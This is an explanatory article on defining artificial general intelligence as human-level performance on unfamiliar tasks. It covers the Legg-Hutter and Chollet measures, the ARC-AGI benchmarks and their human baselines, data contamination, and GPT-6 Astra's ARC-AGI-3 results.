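# Artificial general intelligence defined as matching humans on unfamiliar tasks, and the use of that definition in governance

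## The definition, its history and its rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. One common definition also requires the system to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for as well as a human would. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, distinguishes AGI by competence that carries over from one domain to another without retraining for each task. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, may translate text or predict the structure of proteins very well but cannot apply what it has learned to anything else.

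A video game with no instructions is an everyday example of an unfamiliar task. At first, the player does not know what the buttons do, what the coloured blocks stand for or what counts as winning. She learns to play after a few minutes of pressing buttons, watching what changes and guessing at the goal. The game is unfamiliar to an AI system if neither the system nor its developers prepared for it, so the system cannot rely on recalling a practised solution.

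The definition specifies unfamiliar tasks because skill on a known task can mislead. With enough practice material and computing power, developers can often train a system to a very high standard on a task they know in advance, but the system may still fail at a slightly different one. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman but narrow ability. A high score on a familiar task may therefore mean that the system can work out problems of that kind, or only that developers trained it for that task. Unfamiliar tasks rule out the second explanation, at least when an examiner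 can tell what the system has already seen, which is hard if its training text is a large part of the internet.

Public claims about AGI are rarely this detailed. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of the same threshold, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, a researchers' association, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. Such vagueness does little harm in an interview. It matters more now that the comparison with humans appears in companies' contracts, forecasters' questions and legislators' bills, because someone eventually has to decide whether a system meets it.

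### Two coinages

People coined the term at least twice, with different meanings. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He wrote about the arms race that might follow once factories and armies could run without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It didn't matter to him whether such a system was conscious, as long as it could replace a person in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

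The second coinage came from a search for a book title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing phrase "strong AI" was unsuitable, partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given it a different meaning, concerning whether machines have minds. The blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) differs on some details. It reports that another researcher, Peter Voss, recalled choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg, and it dates the book to 2007, whereas Goertzel dates it to 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

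Goertzel had reservations about the word "general". He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, but that one system can still be more general than another. He also did not treat human ability as an endpoint, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". From early on, the term therefore covered both Gubrud's idea of a replacement for human workers and Goertzel's idea of broad competence, and both are still in use.

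### Legg and Hutter's measure

Five years after suggesting the name "artificial general intelligence", Legg published a formal account of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. They defined it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

In this set-up, an agent and an environment take turns exchanging signals. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent isn't told the goal, so it must find out which actions earn reward, much like the player of the uninstructed game. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after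 a few rounds and changes its guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action;
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given that history;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1;
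- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

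In words: take the agent's expected reward in every computable environment, give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and add up.

Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers can give 58 as the fifth.

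Deep Blue scores badly on this scale. Its expected reward is very high in chess but low in nearly every other environment, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and acts at random a tenth of the time, ranks above Deep Blue, as the chess example suggested it should.

The measure has several gaps as a test of whether a particular system is an AGI. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly either; the measure's inventors offered it as a definition and left practical tests to later work. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor outright, and different weights could rank the same agents differently. The sum also ignores how an agent acquired its skill, so an agent with a vast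 store of prepared answers can score the same as one that works everything out on the spot. François Chollet's later measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, addresses this last gap by measuring how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

The formula also makes no reference to humans. Legg and Hutter left them out deliberately because they wanted an absolute scale, and an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. They wondered whether a human would even score very well, given how much of the brain serves the human senses. But an absolute scale has no threshold at which general intelligence begins. Anyone who needs to decide whether a system is generally intelligent still has to compare it with humans, and the rival definitions differ mostly in how they make that comparison.

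### The rival families

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by what would qualify as an achievement under each. The simplest kind is based on performance on many intellectual tasks. The definition by unfamiliar tasks is closely related to Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. There are four other competing approaches.

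The first rival definition is based on paid work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI primarily as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked it. OpenAI's charter has similar wording. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports a more concrete version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who prefers the term transformative AI. In his test, an AI agent passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI, and the threshold is reached when agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Hiring and output are at least observable, but a developer could meet such a standard by training a system on one occupation after another, without the system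 being able to handle an occupation nobody had anticipated.

Another approach draws on psychologists' test batteries. Researchers divide human cognition into components such as memory and reasoning, test a system on each, and compare its performance with a person's. In the best-known proposal, that person is a well-educated adult. The tests produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses that is often very uneven.

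Google DeepMind's scheme replaces the single threshold with levels, and grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. It can therefore classify a calculator, which gets the top grade for performance and the lowest for range.

Others would drop the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human ability covers a limited range of tasks, so a standard modelled on humans should not be called "general". One possible reply is Goertzel's view that generality is a matter of degree.

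These approaches can disagree about a single system. Aguilera Briones tested them on the claim that current generative models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on performance alone. It did not hold under the test batteries, the levels or the learning-efficiency measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Those who reject the term decline to give a verdict. One person chose and scored the definitions, and the individual verdicts may not hold for newer models because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. The finding that the definitions can disagree still seems secure, since they measure different things. Forecasts also vary with the definition. In a large survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047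 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) groups definitions differently, by whether they rely on breadth of tasks, transfer between tasks, lists of capabilities or a single underlying mechanism. It concludes that none of the four approaches is workable alone.

### Four choices in every version

Any definition that compares AI with humans needs to specify which humans, which tasks, what counts as unfamiliar, and how much time, equipment and money each side may use. Short definitions tend to leave most of these questions open.

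Matching humans could mean matching the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average over everybody, as Fletcher and Khan point out. People also differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, which is why *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "human-level" as a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point. In practice, testers create a reference point, called a human baseline, by recruiting particular people, testing them under particular conditions and choosing a statistic such as the median score. The median of a group of volunteers can be far from the top score among specialists, so a system that scores between them reaches human level on one baseline but not the other.

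Microsoft has described AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, Google as matching it at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI as exceeding it at most economically valuable work. Nobody can test a system on all tasks or even most, so testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Benchmarks favour clearly stated problems with checkable answers, but Fletcher and Khan argue that human intelligence often appears most clearly when goals conflict and information is missing. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

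Whether AGI already exists can depend entirely on what counts as an unfamiliar task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things their developors had not directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better than a person from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require only that the system was not directly trained on the task, while Bach also counts the amount of prior reading against it. Even the weaker condition is hard to check, because the training data may contain the test tasks or close relatives of them, a problem known as contamination.

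**Time, tools and money.** People perform better with more time and better tools, and software does too. A language model taking a test runs inside a harness, the surrounding program that sets its tools, its memory between steps and the form in which it sees the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce such differences with an open-source harness that standardises testing across nine benchmarks. A shared harness makes systems comparable with each other, but it does not settle what would be a fair allowance of time and tools for a human, or whether a system that spends a thousand dollars on a puzzle has matched a person who solved it for almost nothing. Some researchers build such limits into the definition itself.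 Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Researchers can deal with the four open choices by stating their own. A governance trigger is a condition in a charter, contract, policy or law that changes someone's rights or duties when it is met. But when that condition is "AGI", the parties can dispute every choice left open, and some of them will have money at stake. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion's independence is compromised if it comes from a firm that profits from a particular verdict, as a safety standard's would be if the regulated firm had written it, though this does not make the criterion false. Whoever adopts such a trigger therefore also has to decide who may certify that it has been met and who may revise it.

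## Chollet's 2019 definition and the first two ARC tests

Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how an agent acquired its skill. François Chollet, then at Google, built his own definition around how skill is acquired. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to AI laboratories training a system to beat the best human players at a difficult game, then describing the win as a step towards general intelligence. He thought such wins showed very little, because a developer can "buy" skill.

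One way to give a system skill at a task is to write human knowledge of the task into it, as the engineers of a chess program do. The other is to supply practice data until the system has met something close to every situation that could come up. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores past situations with a good response to each, and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could reach any level of skill at any given video game, but it would still be useless at a game it had no data for.

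His real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, although it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that she could also have applied to many other things. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same standard in another way. If an engineer studies a puzzle and writes a program that solves it, Chollet credits the engineer and regards the program as no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

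Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs his tests, uses this idea in *ARC-AGI Series* to define AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". It adds that the system must adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate.

### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a learner practises a task and then produces a finished program, and the examiner tests only the program. The learner might be a training algorithm and the program the trained network that comes out of it. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the learner. With some indices dropped, the learner's intelligence is

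$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

where

- $T$ is one task, and the average runs over every task in the chosen scope;
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task;
- $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it;
- $C$ is one course of practice that brings the learner up to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses credit;
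- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalization difficulty;
- $P_T$ stands for the learner's priors, meaning its built-in knowledge of the task;
- $E_{T,C}$ is the experience it gains in practice.

The formula multiplies skill by how far the learner had to go beyond what it had seen, divides by the learner's prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result over tasks.

An evaluator has to choose which tasks to test, and Chollet chose those that matter to people. He argued that even human intelligence is specialized, and compared it to the human body, which evolved on the savanna and can still climb Everest or swim the Channel, but is unfit for nearly everywhere else in the universe. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and argued that researchers should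 measure general AI against humans, on human tasks.

**Priors.** The remaining quantities, like Legg and Hutter's $K$, are based on the length of the shortest program that does a job. The learner's priors are measured as the fraction of the shortest program for the task that its initial state already supplies, from 0 to 1. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to this fraction.

**Experience** is the relevant information in the practice material that the learner has not yet absorbed, again measured relative to the length of the solution. If a quick learner absorbs all it needs in ten rounds, further rounds of the same material add nothing to its total, whereas a slow learner that needs a hundred rounds has all of them counted.

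**Generalization difficulty** is the fraction of a task's solution that is still missing given the learner's initial state and the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. In Chollet's example, the learner practices on two points on a line, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet gives the most credit for tasks where the simplest rule that fits the practice examples predicts new ones poorly, whereas Legg and Hutter gave the most weight to simple environments.

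The definition of generalization difficulty (GD) also explains why a task has to be new to the developer. A developer may know a task well even if her system has never encountered it, and the ordinary statistical notion of generalization ignores her knowledge. Chollet's "developer-aware" version counts that knowledge, as if she were part of the system. Anything she builds in becomes part of the learner's initial state, which raises the priors and lowers the GD. This rules out ordinary IQ tests for machines, because their question types are public and programmers have been working out the solutions themselves and coding them since the 1960s.

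### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose the shortest program for playing some new game well is 1,000 bits long, and playing well means winning nine games in ten, so $\theta = 0.9$. Systems A and B both reach this level, and both start with 100 of the 1,000 bits built in, so $P = 0.1$. Each practice game offers 20 relevant bits that the player has not yet absorbed.

A absorbs everything at first sight and is ready after 20 games, which makes 400 bits, so $E = 0.4$. B has to see everything ten times. It needs 200 games and 4,000 bits, many of them the same bits over again, so $E = 4$. Built-in knowledge and practice together cover 500 bits of the solution, and each system has to bridge the other half itself, which gives $GD = 0.5$. For a single task with $\omega = 1$ and one certain course of practice,

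$$I_A = 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.9 \qquad\qquad I_B = 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 4} \approx 0.11$$

A and B both win 90 per cent of their games, but under Chollet's definition A is about eight times as intelligent as B. A third system, C, also wins 90 per cent, without any practice, because its developer has programmed in the whole solution. C doesn't have to generalize, so $GD = 0$ and its intelligence on this task is zero.

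The example is simplified. A real scope contains many tasks, and someone has to decide how much each is worth. Two learners would rarely have equal priors or face equal generalization difficulty, since both depend on the learner. More seriously, nobody can count the bits, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's $K$. The full formula also leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk. Chollet listed these as possible additions but set them aside because he thought information was more useful to measure at that stage.

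### Coloured grids

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test is designed to keep the terms in the formula's denominator small, though it doesn't calculate the formula itself. It gives the solver only a few examples of each task, and the tasks require very little prior knowledge.

A puzzle consists of about three example pairs of grids, each grid up to 30 squares by 30, in up to ten colours. In one puzzle, the left-hand grid of each pair shows a red shape some distance from a blue one, and in the right-hand grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce its partner, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every square. One wrong square makes the answer wrong. The solver has to infer the rule from the examples, and every puzzle has a different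 rule. One rule is to continue a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles, and another is to pick out the shape that occurs most often.

The knowledge that these puzzles assume is what developmental psychologists, Elizabeth Spelke above all, call core knowledge, which infants have at birth or acquire very early. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by touching;
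- some things act towards goals;
- small quantities can be counted, compared and added;
- space has basic geometry, such as inside and outside, symmetry and distance.

ARC excludes words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn them. Chollet wrote that psychologists had not settled the exact list of things people know without learning, and that he might not have captured it properly.

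Chollet made most of the 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them hidden. A program could have generated puzzles faster, but a developer could have reverse-engineered it. He acknowledged that he had not measured the puzzles' generalization difficulty or shown that a good score predicts success at anything else, and that the puzzles might overlap enough for an unintelligent shortcut to work. He also described ARC as a test of "broad" generalization, which means coping with unforeseen tasks within one broad category. In his terms, general intelligence needs "extreme" generalization, to entirely new tasks in any field that people deal with, so by the paper's own account a perfect ARC score would not prove general intelligence.

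Programs could solve some of the puzzles by a shortcut, brute-force search, in which they tried huge numbers of combinations of grid operations until one fit the examples. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), all the teams in the first public contest, in 2020, used some form of it. The best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49 per cent. The organizers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests. They reported roughly 10,000 scores to entrants, and each score revealed a tiny amount about the hidden set.

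### The second test and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find by search. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, a small key in the grid shows which colour to give a shape based on how many holes it has, so the solver has to learn a symbol and then use it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third test in the series, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but the human study for ARC-AGI-2 found an average of 2.7 minutes.

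The ARC-AGI-2 study provided much better evidence of human performance than was available for the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the only official evidence came from two people, who scored 97 and 98 per cent. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, mostly in San Diego, and paid each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Participants succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. Their occupation, mathematical background and programming experience showed no clear relation to their performance, which fits the claim that the puzzles need no special training.

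ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. This is true because the team dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Each remaining puzzle had been tried by two to ten people. In individual attempts at these puzzles, people got 66 per cent of the test grids right, or 75 per cent when the team averaged by puzzle. A system that scored 80 per cent would therefore do better than the typical attempt but worse than the panel as a whole, and whether it had "matched humans" would depend on which standard someone had chosen beforehand.

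### From 3 per cent to above 90

For years language models did badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. The best systems of any kind scored about 34 per cent until contest entrants began to use test-time adaptation, in which the system changes or searches while it is working on a puzzle. Some entrants retrained their networks on the few examples given in each puzzle. Test-time adaptation raised the best score in the 2024 contest to 55.5 per cent.

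In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7 per cent when o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent when it made 1,024. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates several times. The current ones are about $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person. Chollet's formula doesn't include computing time, so this expense doesn't matter under it. ARC Prize evidently thought cost did matter, and made it a compulsory part of every reported result.

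Two details weaken the result somewhat. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

The released version of o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. This was the joint highest score of any system tested, but Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5 per cent as noise. The 2025 contest closed in November with a winning score of 24 per cent, at 20 cents a puzzle. In December ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 a puzzle. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic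 Bridge. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was well above that of the typical human attempt, about fourteen months after o3 had scored 3.0 per cent.

Part of the early rise in scores came from the software around the models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the 2025 contest, identifies the technique of the year as the "refinement loop", in which a system produces a candidate solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats. The company Poetiq built a harness that runs this kind of loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness had the model write code for each puzzle, ran the code and sent the mistakes back for correction. The score rose from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost from 81 cents to $31 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* records an observer's objection that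 this was a method for ARC and might not carry over to real work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

### Knowledge or adaptation

Chollet and colleagues lean towards the view that the machines improved because the tasks had become familiar, rather than because the machines had learned to handle unfamiliar ones. They argue that a reasoning model performs well when its training text covers the subject well enough and something can check its answers. They cite the year's successes in competition mathematics and programming, along with ARC itself. They maintain that human reasoning does not depend on prior coverage in the same way. If they are right, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 partly reflects how well training text now covers grid puzzles.

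There is also some direct evidence that a model was trained on ARC material. Language models receive ARC grids as rows of digits, and ARC's own displays show each digit as a particular colour. The prompt that ARC Prize used for testing mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet while working on a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. It could hardly have guessed this, so its training data must have contained a fair amount of ARC material.

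This is a less direct form of contamination than recalling leaked answers. The puzzles used for official scores were not public, although the set used for commercial models had passed through their developers' systems and might have leaked. Chollet and colleagues think the hidden puzzles were so similar to the public ones that a model trained on enough public puzzles was also prepared for the hidden ones. They could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how many points it had added to the scores. The colour code proves that the model knew the format, but not that it would have failed without that knowledge.

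The opposing argument is that adapting to a new rule during the test is exactly what Chollet designed ARC to measure. He made much of this argument himself when the o3 results came out. In ARC Prize's analysis, earlier language models retrieve a stored routine that fits the prompt and apply it. Chollet thought that o3 instead searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, building a new routine from existing pieces. This was partly guesswork, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. But giving older models more computing power had not produced similar results, and he concluded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, discusses the organizers' remark that "refinement is intelligence". It suggests that correcting oneself from feedback is more central to fluid intelligence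 than recognizing patterns is, although machines still correct themselves far less efficiently than people do.

CompressARC, a small system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with many billions in leading language models. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so it has no earlier training data that could contain leaked ARC puzzles. It gets at least 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 right, which shows that some of those puzzles can be solved by adaptation alone. On ARC-AGI-2 it scores 4 per cent, which is within the range that the test's makers regard as noise. Its designers also knew what ARC puzzles look like when they built it, and that knowledge would count among the system's priors under Chollet's definition.

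The two readings can be reconciled. Chollet and colleagues grant that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks slightly outside what they know. A model can work out a rule it has never seen and still depend on training on thousands of puzzles of the same general kind. In terms of the formula, the scores show that $\theta$ rose from almost nothing to above 90 per cent. They give very little information about $P$ and $E$, because nobody has measured how much relevant information these models took in before the test. The latest models may resemble system A, or they may resemble system B after a very long practice session. The obvious experiment is to train the same model with and without ARC material and compare the scores, but nobody outside the laboratories can run it.

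### How a test becomes familiar

In 2019 Chollet advised test designers to avoid any task for which developers could produce new practice data at will, and he thought ARC's handmade puzzles met this condition fairly well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes how the team that won the 2025 contest generated 103,000 valid puzzles by mixing concepts from existing ones. The contest rules allowed this. By then the format had been public for six years, and the contest offered a million dollars in prizes.

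The same thing can happen to any test of unfamiliar tasks. To be useful, a test needs published examples, a known format and a public ranking, which are also what developers need to prepare for it. Keeping the questions secret prevents a system from recalling the answers, but developers still learn what sort of question to expect. ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles were as secret in July 2026 as when the test was new in March 2025, but by then many people and machines had practised on similar ones.

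This raises the question of how different a task must be from earlier ones to count as unfamiliar. Each ARC puzzle is new in that it has its own rule, but all of them are the same familiar kind of puzzle. In principle, generalization difficulty would answer the question with a number for each task and system. Without a way to calculate it, people have to use their judgement, and a developer announcing a result has an incentive to count tasks as unfamiliar.

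ARC Prize has responded by replacing its tests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year in which an official contest will use the second test. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with games that have no instructions, and counts a player's actions to measure how much experience the player needed. Chollet and colleagues defend replacing tests as a method, and quote Chollet's December 2024 criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single score can satisfy that criterion. Judging whether it has been met also depends on how hard people look for such tasks and how inventive they are, so a year without a new one would not by itself show that AGI had arrived.

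## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short video games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, ordinary people could finish the games, while the best language model scored about half a per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. Within days, two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived, a claim that ARC Prize did not endorse.

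### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the keys or the goal, and she learns what a key does by pressing it and watching which cells change. One game, which ARC Prize labels tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The labels are meaningless on purpose, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

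Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add rules and combine them with the old ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the benchmark, names four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. The earlier grid puzzles mostly tested model-building, since they gave the solver all the evidence at the start. As in those puzzles, the designers assume players have only core knowledge, so they leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

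The designers wanted each game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random key-pressing should almost never complete a level, with some leniency for tutorials.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and another 55 fully private ones for its contest. It made the public games easier and gave the hidden ones mostly different rules, because it believed the hidden puzzles in its earlier tests had been too similar to the public ones. A score on the public games is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent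 on them by replaying recorded human moves.

### Counting actions

Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. The scoring rule, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, also compares the number of actions the AI took with the number a person needed. For one completed level the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $a$ is the AI's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline, meaning the number taken by the median person among those who finished that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning and calls to other software don't count as actions, so a system may think for as long as it likes between moves. (The formula printed in the paper applies the square after the cap, which would allow 132 per cent, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 115.)

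Suppose five people finish a level, in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The baseline is the middle one, 20. An AI that takes 25 actions scores $(20/25)^2$, or 64 per cent. If it takes 40 it scores 25 per cent, and if it takes 17 it reaches the cap. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. Without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 50 per cent.

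Later levels count more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An AI that matched the baseline on the first four levels and scored 64 per cent on the last would get $(10 + 5 \times 0.64)/15$, or 88 per cent, for the game. If it never finished the last level, it could get at most 10/15, however quickly it played the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

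ARC Prize changed this rule soon after launch. The baseline originally came from the second-best player, and the score for a level was capped at 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median player and the 115 per cent cap to 14 April. One reason was that a single lucky player could set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest possible number of actions out of reach.

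ARC Prize estimated that the revision added about half a percentage point to scores. The effect is much larger for a system that finishes most levels. In the example, the old baseline would have been 15, and 25 actions would have earned 36 per cent instead of 64. Astra's scores use the easier baseline, although ARC Prize adopted it months before any system scored high enough for the change to make much difference.

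### What "humans can solve 100 per cent" means

The baselines come from a study of members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the benchmark paper reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could attempt each game once, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and got through about nine games on average. The organizers didn't mention AI. They excluded a few people who had skipped rapidly through the games, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus.

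About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the benchmark. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim describes the panel's combined results, and individual players often failed. According to ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

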